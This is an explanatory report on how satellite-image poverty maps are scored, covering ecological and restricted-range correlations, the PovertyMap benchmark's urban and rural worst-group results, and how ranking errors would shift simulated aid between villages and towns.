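The figures for states and divisions are correlations between percentages, such as the percentage of a state's people who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate. About 16% of Black people and 3% of white people were illiterate, so race only weakly predicted whether a particular person could read. But divisions with a higher percentage of Black people consistently had higher illiteracy rates, which produced the correlation of 0.946.

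In the second row, the correlation even changes sign. About 10% of people born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3% of those born in the country, yet divisions with many immigrants had less illiteracy than others. This can happen if immigrants settle mainly where few native-born people are illiterate.

Robinson connected the correlations in an equation that, rearranged, reads

$$R = \eta_p\,\eta_y\,r_e + \sqrt{1-\eta_p^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_y^2}\;r_w$$

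where $r_e$ is the correlation between group means, weighted by group size, and $r_w$ is the correlation within groups. The squares $\eta_p^2$ and $\eta_y^2$ are the shares of the variance in each variable that lie between groups. (The equation is exact if $r_w$ comes from the pooled covariance and variances within groups. Robinson describes it as an average of the groups' correlations, which is the same thing when the spreads are equal.)

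With two groups, $r_e$ is 1 as long as the group with the higher mean prediction is also the richer one, because two points always lie on a straight line. The equation then gives the same result as the formula for urban and rural places. In the example with an overall correlation of 0.83, the weights are 0.69 on $r_e$ and 0.29 on $r_w$. If the spreads and the group means stayed fixed, raising the within-group correlation by 0.1 would therefore raise the overall correlation by only about 0.03.

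Robinson concluded that correlations between areas could not substitute for correlations between individuals. An overall correlation over villages is a less extreme case because it includes the differences within groups, but those differences can have very little weight.

The correlation also depends on the size of the areas. Both of Robinson's area correlations were stronger for the nine divisions than for the 48 states. Merging small areas into larger ones makes each area more varied inside, and Robinson found that this usually strengthens the area correlation. A poverty map's correlation may therefore be higher over district averages than over villages, even with the same predictions.

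### Why a narrow range lowers the correlation

A low within-group correlation can mislead in the other direction, by making a model's errors seem larger than they are. Suppose each prediction equals the true wealth plus an independent error with a standard deviation of σ. The correlation is then

$$r = \frac{s_y}{\sqrt{s_y^2+\sigma^2}}$$

If σ stays at 0.5 and only the spread of true wealth changes, the result is:

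| Spread of true wealth ($s_y$) | Typical error (σ) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The errors are equally large in every row. If all the villages in a group had the same wealth, the correlation with any wealth measure that had random error would average zero, however small the errors were.

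Medical statisticians have warned about this effect for decades. In *Applying the Right Statistics*, Bland and Altman (2003) generated 100 true values and two measurements of each, with the same amount of random error throughout. The correlation between the two measurements was 0.86 across all 100 values, but 0.60 for true values below 10 and 0.62 for those above.

It is easy to mistake this effect for a weaker relationship within the groups. *Correlation in restricted ranges of data* (Bland and Altman, 2011) discusses a study of 150 diabetic patients in which waist size and body mass index had a correlation of 0.85. The correlations were much lower among patients with an index between 25 and 35, and the study concluded that the relationship there was weak or absent. Bland and Altman divided data from another population into four ranges of body mass index, and the correlation was lower in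 every range than in the whole sample. Apart from chance variation, the line relating the two measurements was the same in every range.

A single extreme observation can raise a correlation without changing the fitted line. *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (King, 1986) starts with three observations, (2, 5), (4, 5) and (4, 6), whose correlation is 0.50. Adding a fourth at (20, 9.5), exactly on the line fitted to the other three, leaves the line unchanged but raises the correlation to 0.98. One rich capital city in a sample of villages could have a similar effect.

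Personnel researchers call this range restriction. An employer checking how well a test predicts job performance can usually observe the performance of only the people it hired, whose test scores vary less than those of all applicants. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* distinguishes direct restriction, where selection uses the test score itself, from indirect restriction, where selection uses a third variable that correlates with the score. Scoring a poverty map on rural places alone is indirect restriction, because it selects places by the urban-rural division, which correlates with both predicted and true wealth.

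According to *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, the psychologist Cyril Burt described the related fallacy of judging an entrance examination by how well it predicts the order of merit among those who passed. The examination was meant to separate these people from those who failed, and the correlation among those admitted leaves out most of how well it did this. Similarly, the correlation among rural places is the wrong measure for a map that an agency uses to choose among all the places in a country.

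Bland and Altman see no point in looking within categories of one variable when the relationship is clear across the whole group. That advice suits someone asking whether two quantities are related. But for an agency that works only in villages, a correlation of 0.45 among them is an accurate measure of how hard they will be to rank, even if it is low because the villages are so alike.

### How much of the gap a narrow range explains

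Statisticians can estimate what a correlation would be over a wider range. For direct restriction, the standard correction by the psychologist Robert Thorndike is

$$r_c = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1+(u^2-1)\,r^2}}$$

where *u* is the standard deviation in the full population divided by the standard deviation in the restricted group. In the example with *r* = 0.5, true wealth has a standard deviation of 1 within each group and √2.44, or 1.56, over all places. The corrected correlation is 0.67, so the wider range of wealth alone would raise the correlation from 0.5 to 0.67. The overall correlation was 0.83.

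The rest of the difference arises because the predictions change more per unit of true wealth between the urban and rural groups than within them. Within a group, the prediction rises by 0.25 on average for each extra unit of true wealth ($r s_p/s_y$). Between the groups, true wealth differs by 2.4 and the predictions differ by 2.0, or 0.83 per unit, more than three times as much.

As *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* notes, Thorndike's formulas assume that the two variables have a straight-line relationship and that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere. The example violates the first assumption, so the gap between the corrected within-group correlation and the overall one is informative. If the gap is small, the narrow range could account for the low score within groups. If the corrected correlation is much lower, the model is probably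 getting much of its overall score from the difference between the groups. This is not necessarily a fault, since a model that has good evidence of whether a place is urban, but poor evidence of anything else, should rely on the good evidence.

### Squared error and signed error by group

The correlation alone cannot show whether a low score within a group comes from large errors or from a narrow range. Two further measures can settle the question if researchers report them separately for each group. The mean squared error (MSE) measures the size of the errors. The mean signed error, which is the average of prediction minus true value, shows whether the model places the whole group too high or too low. If *b* is a group's mean signed error, then

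$$\text{MSE} = b^2 + s_p^2 + s_y^2 - 2\,r\,s_p s_y$$

The correlation appears in only one of the four terms, so groups with the same correlation can have very different errors. The group with the lower correlation can even have the smaller errors. Suppose a calibrated model has these results:

| | Spread of true wealth | Correlation | MSE if every prediction is the group's mean | Model's MSE | Square root of model's MSE |
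|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Rural | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Rural places are the worse group by correlation, but urban places are worse by squared error. Both rankings are correct because the model's estimate for a village is typically closer to the truth than its estimate for an urban neighbourhood, but the villages differ so little that even these smaller errors change their ranking. Compared with predicting the group's mean for every place, the model reduces squared error by only about 20% in the rural group and by 64% in the urban group.

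A model's squared error needs to be compared with the error from predicting each group's mean, because an overall squared error has the same weakness as an overall correlation. In the earlier example with *d* = 1.2, predicting the overall mean for every place gives a squared error of 2.44. Predicting the urban mean for urban places and the rural mean for rural ones reduces this to 1.00. The model with a within-group correlation of 0.5 reduces it further, but only to 0.79. The model's error is about two thirds lower than 2.44, but an urban-rural label alone would achieve most of that reduction.

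A constant error shows up in the mean signed error but does not change the correlation. If the model in the table added 0.6 to its estimate for every village, the rural correlation would still be 0.45, but the squared error would rise from 0.20 to 0.56. An agency that ranked urban and rural places together would then miss many poor villages.

Such errors are expected when a model has limited information, because training to minimize squared error pulls uncertain predictions towards the overall mean. In the example with *m* = 1 and *d* = 1.2, the model's predictions are on average 0.2 too high for rural places and 0.2 too low for urban places, if its overall mean is right. Aiken and colleagues found errors in these directions in their study of ten countries and suggest the pull towards the mean as a possible explanation.

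Bland and Altman recommend reporting limits of agreement, which are the mean error plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the errors. If the errors are roughly normal and their spread is similar throughout the range, about 95% of them fall within these limits. For the rural places in the table, without the added bias, the limits are about −0.9 and 0.9. These limits are wide compared with the standard deviation of the villages' true wealth, which is 0.5, so a predicted difference of 0.3 between two villages is weak evidence about which one is poorer.

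## The PovertyMap benchmark

Koh and colleagues evaluate models separately on PovertyMap's urban and rural places because a significant part of the performance of earlier poverty-mapping models came from telling the two apart.

### Five splits of 23 countries

Other datasets in WILDS have one fixed division into training and test data. PovertyMap is small enough for researchers to train on five, each with a different set of unseen countries. In every split, the 19,669 places fall into five parts:

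| Part of the data | Countries | Places | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 13 or 14 | about 10,000 | Fit the network |
| Validation, seen countries | The same 13 or 14 | about 1,000 | Check progress |
| Test, seen countries | The same 13 or 14 | about 1,000 | In-distribution score |
| Validation, unseen countries | 4 or 5 others | about 4,000 | Choose settings |
| Test, unseen countries | 4 or 5 others | about 4,000 | Out-of-distribution score |

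All five parts contain urban and rural places in similar proportions. By the counts in *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (Crasto and Rolf, 2025), rural places make up 66% of the training data and 62% of the test data from unseen countries. The main shift is therefore the change of countries.

Koh and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, on images with eight channels, seven from Landsat and one of night lights. They trained it for up to 200 passes through the data to minimize the squared error of predicted wealth. They kept the version with the highest correlation on the validation places in unseen countries, and did not use the test countries to choose it.

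For each split *s*, they computed the urban and the rural correlation and took the lower of the two. The worst-group score is the average of these five values:

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\min\left(r_s^{\text{urban}},\ r_s^{\text{rural}}\right)$$

With standard training (ERM), the correlation in unseen countries averaged 0.46 for rural areas and 0.59 for urban areas. The worst-group score, which takes the lower of the two correlations in each split and then averages across splits, was 0.45. Because this is below the rural average, urban areas must have had the lower correlation in at least one split.

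The minimum is taken over two groups, urban and rural, not 46. In any one split, the rural group pools four or five countries, so the model's failure in one country may not show in the rural correlation. Suppose five countries have equally many rural places, with the same mean and spread of wealth and of predictions. If the correlation is 0.56 in four of them and zero in the fifth, the rural correlation is about 0.45, the same as if it were 0.45 in every country.

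Yeh and colleagues scored each country separately. Their model explained at least 50% of the variation in wealth in every held-out country, with a median of about 70%. But those figures combine urban and rural places, so the model could score well in a country while ranking its villages poorly.

Scoring urban and rural places separately in each country would close this gap, but the scores would be noisier. A split has eight to ten such groups in its unseen test countries, each with a few hundred places, many of them close together.

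### Scores in seen and unseen countries

Koh and colleagues compared ERM with three methods that use each training location's country. CORAL penalizes differences in the means and covariances of the network's features between countries. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is meant to learn features that have the same relation to wealth in every country. Group DRO minimizes the loss in the country where it is highest.

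| Method | Overall, seen countries | Overall, unseen | Worst group, seen countries | Worst group, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| CORAL | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| IRM | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Group DRO | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

For ERM, the overall correlation was 0.25 higher than the worst-group score in countries the model had trained on. The gap grew to 0.33 in unseen countries because the worst-group score fell by 0.12 and the overall correlation by 0.04.

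The overall correlation would fall only slightly if the model could still tell urban from rural places but ranked places within each group less well. The average of the urban and rural correlations was about 0.62 in seen countries (0.66 urban, 0.57 rural) and about 0.53 in unseen countries. If half the variance in wealth lies between the two groups, then by the previous section's formula for a calibrated model, this drop would lower the overall correlation from 0.83 to 0.80, close to the observed change from 0.82 to 0.78. This calculation assumes groups of equal size and spread, so it shows only that the figures are consistent with each other.

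CORAL and IRM perform similarly to ERM partly because their training was almost the same. When Koh and colleagues tuned the two methods, they selected the weakest penalty they had tried for each.

The standard deviation of the worst-group scores in unseen countries is 0.06 or 0.07 for every method in the table. It measures variation between the five splits, and some sets of unseen countries are harder than others. Koh and colleagues warn that this makes comparisons between methods look noisier than they are.

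The scores in seen countries may be slightly inflated. Koh and colleagues divided the places in those countries at random, so test images can overlap training images, which Yeh and colleagues had prevented. Koh and colleagues consider the random division reasonable because memorizing an area becomes more useful as surveys cover more of a country. But part of the fall from 0.57 to 0.45 may come from the loss of nearby training places rather than from the change of country.

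The benchmark's overall correlation is also lower than the 0.84 that corresponds to Yeh and colleagues' result in unseen countries. Their figure is an average over separate countries and survey years, and they used separate networks for daytime images and night lights. This worked better for them than stacking all the channels in a single network, as PovertyMap's standard model does. They also started the daytime network from weights learned on ordinary photographs.

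### Unfamiliar countries

Koh and colleagues trained a second model on places from all 23 countries to find out whether the test countries were inherently hard to predict. The training set stayed the same size, so it covered more countries with fewer places from each. Moving some test places into the training set left smaller test sets.

| Training data | Test places | Overall | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
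| Training countries only | Training countries | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Training countries only | Test countries | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| All countries | Training countries | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| All countries | Test countries | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Training on all countries raised the rural correlation in the test countries from 0.46 to 0.60. With examples from those countries, the model ranked their villages about as well as villages in the training countries. The urban correlation rose less, from 0.59 to 0.65. This experiment gives the best evidence for any cause of the low rural score, because it changed the countries but kept the amount of data constant. However, the added training places could be close to the test places, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model needed examples from the same country or from the same neighbourhood.

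The experiment also doesn't show what the model needed to learn about each country. Koh and colleagues suggest the meaning of roofs and the health of crops. Satellites measure crop health well, and green fields may be a sign of wealth in rural areas, but how green a field looks depends on the climate and the crop. Mean wealth also varies by country, from about −0.4 to 0.8 on the index. Yeh and colleagues found no strong relationship between how well their model did in a held-out country and that country's poverty rate, urbanization, agriculture or income inequality.

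Even when the training data included places from every country, the correlation was only 0.60 in rural areas, compared with 0.83 overall. The remaining difference of 0.23 must have another cause.

### Night lights, displaced coordinates and narrow ranges

Koh and colleagues suggest that models that rely on night lights could do worse in rural areas, where the light is uniformly faint or absent. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. In the only related experiment, they removed the night-light channel, and the correlation in unseen countries fell by 0.04 overall and by 0.06 among rural places.

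Night lights are thus useful in rural areas too, perhaps because they distinguish lit villages from unlit ones. The result doesn't show whether darkness lowers the rural score. A direct test would compare how well the model ranks lit villages with how well it ranks unlit ones.

Survey coordinates are another source of error, especially in rural areas. To protect households' privacy, the DHS randomly displaces each cluster's published location by up to 2 km in urban areas and up to 10 km in rural ones. The images are centred on these published locations, so the network may learn from a picture of the wrong place.

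Each image is 6.72 km wide. If the DHS has moved an urban location's coordinates by the full 2 km, the image still covers at least 62% of the area that a correctly centred image would show. If it has moved a village's coordinates by 5 km, the image covers about a quarter of that area. When the shift is more than 4.75 km, half the diagonal of the image, the village's true location is outside the image. Koh and colleagues expect the true location to be inside the image most of the time.

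Yeh and colleagues measured the effect of displacement by adding more of it. They moved the training locations by increasing distances, retrained the model each time, and scored it on test data with and without the same extra displacement. Performance fell as displacement grew, but much more slowly when the test locations had no extra displacement. Wrong locations in the test data make a model look worse than it is, because the score compares its prediction for one area with the label from another. An agency that knows its villages' exact locations could expect somewhat better predictions than the benchmark suggests.

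Yeh and colleagues extended the trend backward to zero displacement and estimated that the existing displacement lowers r-squared by 0.07. Without displacement, their model would then have an r-squared of 0.77 instead of 0.70, or an *r* of 0.88 instead of 0.84. The estimate covers urban and rural places together. If the r-squared among PovertyMap's rural places also rose by 0.07, the rural correlation in unseen countries would go from 0.46 to 0.53. The gain could be larger because the DHS moves rural places further, but confirming this would require repeating the experiment for rural places alone.

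The narrow range of wealth among villages may also help explain the lower rural correlation. Urban places in PovertyMap are on average much richer than rural ones, so restricting the test to rural places removes much of the variation in wealth. If the standard deviation of wealth over all places were 1.4 times that among rural places, the previous section's correction for a narrow range would raise a rural correlation of 0.60 to about 0.72. This would close roughly half the gap to the overall correlation of 0.83.

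The factor of 1.4 is only an illustration. Koh and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their PovertyMap results don't include squared errors by group, which could settle it. Yeh and colleagues observed that much of their model's explanatory power came from separating richer places from poorer ones, and less from separating the poor from the near-poor. Either a narrow range or a lack of visible differences between poor villages would produce that pattern.

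Some of the apparent error in the satellite predictions is probably error in the surveys. Yeh and colleagues compared both the predictions and the survey figures with census data from eight countries, averaged over districts, and the survey figures agreed with the census only slightly better than the predictions did. Their model also did somewhat worse in villages where wealth varied more between households. Such villages may be harder to judge from satellite images, or their survey averages may be less reliable.

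The random selection of households is probably a minor part of this. If household wealth within a village has a standard deviation of 0.6, the average over 26 households, the typical number in the survey, has a standard error of about 0.12. If villages' true average wealth had a standard deviation of 0.5, this noise would lower a correlation by only about 3%, for example from 0.60 to 0.58. Wrong answers from respondents would add further error.

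Displaced coordinates, survey error and faint night lights affect both seen and unseen countries. They can help explain why the rural correlation was only about 0.6 even in countries the model had trained on, but they explain less convincingly why it fell to 0.46 in new countries.

### Why Group DRO scored lowest

Group DRO trains models to perform well on the worst group, but its worst-group score in unseen countries was 0.39, the lowest of the four methods. Koh and colleagues do not explain this result, so the explanation below is an inference from how they set up the method.

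Group DRO used countries as its groups in training and gave more weight to whichever country had the highest loss, but the score is based on urban and rural groups. The weighting does not favour rural places over urban ones, and none of the training countries appear in the test.

Training also minimized squared error, while the score is a correlation. In the previous section's example, group DRO with urban and rural groups would give more weight to the urban places because their squared error is larger. But the rural places have the lower correlation, so they determine the worst-group score.

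Later results suggest that using countries as groups was not the main problem. Crasto and Rolf report running Group DRO with urban and rural labels as the groups. Its worst-group score was 0.41, against 0.45 for ERM, so matching the training groups to the scored groups brought no clear improvement. The remaining explanations are that the model is trained on squared error but scored on correlation, and that neither set of groups gives it information about the unseen countries. Training a model to raise the lowest within-group correlation could help separate these explanations.

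### Adding images without surveys

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 261,396 satellite images without wealth scores to PovertyMap, because images of unsurveyed places are plentiful even in countries with no wealth data. The new images come from the same 23 countries as the original ones, and the surveyed places and scoring rules are unchanged. In one of the five splits, 55,275 of the new images come from the held-out test countries.

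They tested five methods that could learn from the images of the test countries. CORAL and DANN both train the network to produce similar features for training and test countries, and DANN does so with a second network trained to tell the two apart. FixMatch and Noisy Student use a model's own predictions on the new images as if they were survey results. SwAV trains the network to recognize altered versions of the same image as similar before training it to predict wealth.

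| Method | Worst group, seen countries | Worst group, unseen |
|---|---|---|
| ERM without altered images | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| ERM | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| SwAV | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Noisy Student | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| CORAL | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| DANN | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| FixMatch | 0.54 | 0.30 |

In every row except the first, the models were trained on randomly altered copies of the images, such as flipped, distorted or recoloured ones. Every method that used the extra images did worse than ERM, which did not use them.

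Sagawa and colleagues point out that researchers developed most such methods to sort ordinary photographs into classes, whereas PovertyMap requires predicting a number from images that include infrared and heat bands. This can't be the whole reason, because SwAV also fell short, and its first stage doesn't depend on the final task. CORAL and DANN may have fallen short for a further reason. If the test countries are poorer than the training countries, their images should produce different features, and forcing the features to match would erase part of the difference the model needs.

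ERM scored 0.49 in this comparison, up from 0.45 in the original benchmark. In seen countries, it scored 0.66, up from 0.57. The surveyed places and the metrics were the same, but Sagawa and colleagues had searched for new training settings. The altered images did not cause the improvement, since ERM did as well without them. Crasto and Rolf later ran ERM in a setup like the original one and also got 0.45. A lead of 0.04 over a figure from another paper is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

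### A model that uses location

Crasto and Rolf obtained the highest scores covered here by giving the model each place's coordinates as well as its image. The February 2026 version of their paper reports an overall correlation of 0.82 and a worst-group score of 0.57 in unseen countries, compared with 0.78 and 0.45 for ERM. On 14 November 2025, the top worst-group score on the benchmark's public leaderboard was 0.53.

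Their aim was to replace fixed groups with a description of location that varies smoothly. A label such as "rural" treats all villages alike and draws a sharp line between a large village and a small town. Coordinates let the model treat nearby places similarly and distant ones differently. The best version works as follows:

1. A location encoder turns latitude and longitude into a list of 256 numbers. It uses GeoCLIP, a model that other researchers had trained to match photographs from the website Flickr with the places where people took them. Crasto and Rolf left GeoCLIP unchanged and trained a small network on top of it.
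2. A ResNet-18 turns the satellite image into a list of image features.
3. A layer called FiLM multiplies each image feature by one number and adds another. Both numbers depend on the location.
4. A linear formula turns the adjusted features into a wealth prediction.

With *x* for the image, *c* for the coordinates, *g* for the image network and ℓ for the location encoder, the prediction is

$$\hat y = h\big(\gamma(\ell(c)) \odot g(x) + \beta(\ell(c))\big)$$

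Here γ contains the multipliers, β contains the additions, *h* is the final linear formula, and ⊙ means that each feature has its own multiplier. Suppose one feature measures how much metal roofing an image contains. Its multiplier could be 1.5 in a region where metal roofs indicate wealth and 0.1 in a region where they are only weakly related to wealth. The same image would then lead to different predictions in the two regions.

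During training, a further linear layer tries to predict from the location numbers whether a place is urban or rural. Its error adds to the training loss with a weight of 0.2:

$$\text{loss} = \text{squared error of wealth} + 0.2 \times \text{error of the urban-rural prediction}$$

This second task is meant to make the location encoder produce numbers that reflect the groups. The layer is needed only during training, so the finished model needs coordinates but no urban-rural label. The additions raise the number of trainable parameters from 11.2 million to about 12.3 million.

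The results for variants of the model indicate which parts matter:

| Model | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, image only | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| FiLM with urban-rural label instead of coordinates | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| FiLM with sines and cosines of the coordinates | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| FiLM with SatCLIP | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| FiLM with random Fourier features | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| FiLM with GeoCLIP | 0.82 | 0.57 |
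| FiLM with GeoCLIP, no urban-rural prediction | 0.82 | 0.57 |

The last two rows are equal, so adding the urban-rural prediction did not change the best model's scores on this dataset, but it raised the worst-group score by 0.02 for the version with plain sines and cosines. Pretraining on other data was not essential either. Random Fourier features, a richer set of waves computed from the coordinates alone, did about as well as the pretrained location encoders GeoCLIP and SatCLIP.

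The urban-rural label by itself raised the overall correlation by 0.02 and lowered the worst-group score by the same amount. Both changes are within the noise, but they are in the directions one would expect from a label that helps separate the two groups and gives no information about differences within them.

The uncertainty figures in the two papers are not directly comparable. Koh and colleagues give standard deviations across the five splits, while Crasto and Rolf give standard errors, which are smaller by a factor of √5. For ERM's worst-group score, a standard deviation of 0.06 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.03, which is what Crasto and Rolf report for both ERM and their best model.

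If the two estimates were independent, the lead of 0.12 over ERM would be nearly three times its standard error. This is only a rough guide, because the models share splits and many places appear in more than one split.

Crasto and Rolf tried twelve versions of their method on PovertyMap, so their best test score is probably somewhat too high. Most of the gain is probably not due to luck, because all four location encoders scored at least 0.52 with FiLM. The 0.04 lead over the leaderboard's previous best is less certain.

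Progress has been large by the benchmark's measures. In unseen countries, the best model scores 0.82 overall and 0.57 in the worst group, equal to the original ERM model's scores in countries it had trained on. The gap between the overall and worst-group scores shrank from 0.33 to 0.25. Even so, a correlation of 0.57 means the predictions account for only about a third of the variation in wealth within the worst group.

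It is uncertain how much of the gain would help an agency working inside one country. Because *h* is linear, the additions β change each prediction by an amount that depends only on location. A model could use this amount to predict that villages in one part of Africa are richer than those in another, and could extend the pattern to a country without training data from its neighbours. That would raise the correlation of the pooled rural group without improving the ranking of villages within any one country. PovertyMap lists the country of every place, so researchers could check this by computing the rural correlation separately for each unseen country.

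## Other poverty maps and the aid decisions based on them

Poverty maps built with other images, models and surveys also rank places less accurately within urban or rural areas than across a whole country. Some of the studies that produced these maps also simulate aid programmes, which shows how ranking errors affect who would receive help.

### From five African countries to 23

In 2016, Jean, Burke and colleagues, in *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty*, predicted living standards from daytime satellite images in Nigeria, Tanzania, Uganda, Malawi and Rwanda. Individual surveys typically covered only hundreds of places, too few to train a large network directly. They therefore used transfer learning, in which a network first learns a related task that has plenty of data:

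1. They started with a network that could already sort ordinary photographs into categories.
2. They trained it further to predict the brightness of night lights from daytime images. Both kinds of image exist for the Earth's whole land surface.
3. They used the image features it had learned as inputs to a ridge regression, a linear formula with a penalty on large weights, and fitted this formula to the survey data.

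Separate models for each country explained 55 to 75% of the variation in asset wealth between places. Four of the countries had recent data on household consumption, and there the models explained 37 to 55% of the variation. Models trained on other countries did worse than local ones, but often only slightly.

The scores were lower among poor places. Jean and colleagues compared their model with night lights alone in places where consumption was below twice the international poverty line of $1.90 per person per day. The model's r-squared was higher by 0.10 on average, an increase of 81.2%, which implies an r-squared of about 0.12 for night lights and 0.22 for the model. Across places at all levels of consumption or wealth, the models trained on several countries together had an r-squared of at least 0.44. Some of the drop must come from the narrower range of consumption among poor places.

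Yeh and colleagues extended the approach to 23 countries. In countries left out of training, the model explained about 70% of the variation on average and at least 50% in each country. They take this as evidence that the model does more than separate rich countries from poor ones. When they scored urban and rural places separately, the r-squared was 0.40 in one group and 0.32 in the other, compared with 0.67 for all places together.

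Yeh and colleagues conclude that some of the model's performance comes from the urban-rural difference, but that the model can still distinguish wealth levels within each group. The figures support this, since 0.32 is well above zero, though it is less than half of 0.67. The corresponding *r* is 0.57, higher than PovertyMap's 0.45, although the models and scoring rules differ.

Wealth differs greatly between villages, but the average change within a village over a few years was only 0.08 standard deviations of the index. Yeh and colleagues could explain only 15 to 17% of the variation in these changes, and less than 1% with models that used night lights alone. They point out that noise in the two surveys could easily hide such small changes. A map that ranks villages well in one year may therefore be a poor guide to which villages have become poorer since.

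### Ten countries scored by group

Aiken and colleagues tested whether the urban-rural pattern holds elsewhere, using surveys from Colombia, Honduras, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines and the United States. The places were neighbourhoods and villages in most countries, but municipalities in Mexico and larger census areas in the United States.

Aiken and colleagues described each place with image features from MOSAIKS, a public system that passes satellite images through a network with random weights that are never trained. The features are therefore computed the same way for every country and task. They then trained a ridge regression to predict wealth from the features of a random 75% of a country's places and tested it on the other 25%. They repeated this with 100 random splits in each country and averaged the results.

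A test place in such a split can have close neighbours in the training data. The scores therefore show how well a model fills gaps within a surveyed country, which is an easier task than PovertyMap's. The rank correlations were still lower within groups:

| Places in the test | Rank correlation, lowest to highest country |
|---|---|
| All places | 0.71 to 0.83 |
| Urban places only | 0.51 to 0.74 |
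| Rural places only | 0.40 to 0.82 |

In every country, at least one of the two groups had a correlation more than 0.09 below the national figure. A gap therefore appears even when the training and test places are in the same country, though testing in an unfamiliar country can widen it, as it does in PovertyMap.

Models ranked rural places more accurately than urban ones in seven of the ten countries, and urban places more accurately only in Colombia, Peru and the United States. A developer who assumed that models always did worse on rural places would have protected the wrong group in Kenya or Nigeria. The worst-group score avoids this mistake because it doesn't fix the group in advance.

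To see how much of the national score could come from recognizing towns, Aiken and colleagues trained a second model on the same features to predict only whether a place was urban, then used its predicted probability as a wealth score. In Honduras, this score had a rank correlation with true wealth of 0.75, against 0.82 for the model trained on wealth. In Indonesia, the figures were 0.71 and 0.78. The gap was much larger in Mexico (0.57 against 0.83) and in the United States (0.24 against 0.71), where urban places are not much richer than rural ones.

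National scores also tended to be higher in countries where wealth and urbanization were more closely related. This trend did not hold within urban or rural areas, and may even have reversed.

### Who would receive the aid

Aiken and colleagues then simulated a programme that gives aid to the fifth of places with the lowest predicted wealth. The hit rate is the share of selected places that are actually in the poorest fifth. It is also the share of the poorest fifth that receives aid, because the two groups are the same size. A lottery would have a hit rate of 20%.

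| Programme | Hit rate, lowest to highest country |
|---|---|
| Poorest fifth of all places | 54 to 71% |
| Poorest fifth of urban places | 46 to 65% |
| Poorest fifth of rural places | 38 to 73% |

The maps were much better than a lottery everywhere. But in the country with the lowest rural hit rate, more than six in ten villages selected by a rural programme would not have been among the poorest fifth.

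Accuracy makes such programmes look better. If a programme selects a share *s* of places and has a hit rate *h*, the share of places it treats correctly is

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - 2s(1-h)$$

The factor of 2 is there because every wrong selection also leaves out a place that should have received aid. With *s* at 20%, a hit rate of 54% gives an accuracy of almost 82%, while a programme that helped nobody would have an accuracy of 80%. Yeh and colleagues report an accuracy of 81% for a simulated programme aimed at places below median wealth. That is a stronger result than 82% for the poorest fifth, because a lottery for half of all places would be only 50% accurate.

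Errors can also shift aid between urban and rural areas. The table gives the rural share of the selected places when Aiken and colleagues ranked them by surveyed wealth and by predicted wealth:

| Country | Rural share by survey | Rural share by prediction | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 97.4% | 92.4% | −4.9 |
| Colombia | 88.9% | 84.7% | −4.2 |
| Honduras | 99.7% | 96.3% | −3.5 |
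| Kenya | 90.9% | 87.6% | −3.3 |
| Nigeria | 93.1% | 90.7% | −2.4 |
| Mexico | 90.2% | 88.5% | −1.7 |
| Indonesia | 97.8% | 96.5% | −1.3 |
| India | 100.0% | 99.3% | −0.7 |
| United States | 50.0% | 52.1% | +2.1 |
| Philippines | 90.3% | 93.6% | +3.3 |

In eight countries, rural areas received too little aid. In the Philippines and the United States they received too much.

A few percentage points can be a large change for the smaller group. In the Philippines, urban places made up 9.7% of the poorest fifth but only 6.4% of the places selected for aid, so about a third of the aid that should have gone to poor urban areas went to rural ones. In Peru, urban places made up 2.6% of the poorest fifth but 7.6% of the places selected, nearly three times as much.

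Even so, most of the wrong selections were probably mistakes within a group. In Honduras, only 3.7% of the selected places were urban. The national hit rate was at most 71% in every country, so at least 29% of the places selected in Honduras were not in the poorest fifth. At least 25% of the selections were therefore villages that received aid in error, almost always in place of poorer villages. A national programme in such a country depends on how well the model ranks villages, even though the model's overall correlation mostly measures something else.

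### Two causes of misallocation

Aiken and colleagues propose two causes. First, uncertain predictions shrink towards the overall mean, which can bring some urban places into the programme instead of poorer rural ones. Second, models rely too heavily on signs of urbanization. A poor neighbourhood in a city looks urban, so the model rates it as fairly wealthy and the programme misses it.

The two causes work in opposite directions, and a simple calculation, derived for this report, shows when each has the larger effect. If there are equal numbers of urban and rural places, and wealth is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the rural share of the poorest fifth depends only on the gap between the two means divided by the spread within the groups. The rural share of the predicted poorest fifth depends in the same way on the gap and spread of the predictions.

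| | Gap between means | Spread within groups | Gap divided by spread | Rural share of the lowest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True wealth | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 82% |
| Predictions that are all pulled halfway to the mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 82% |
| True wealth plus random noise | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 74% |
| Predictions with the right gap but half the spread | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 97% |

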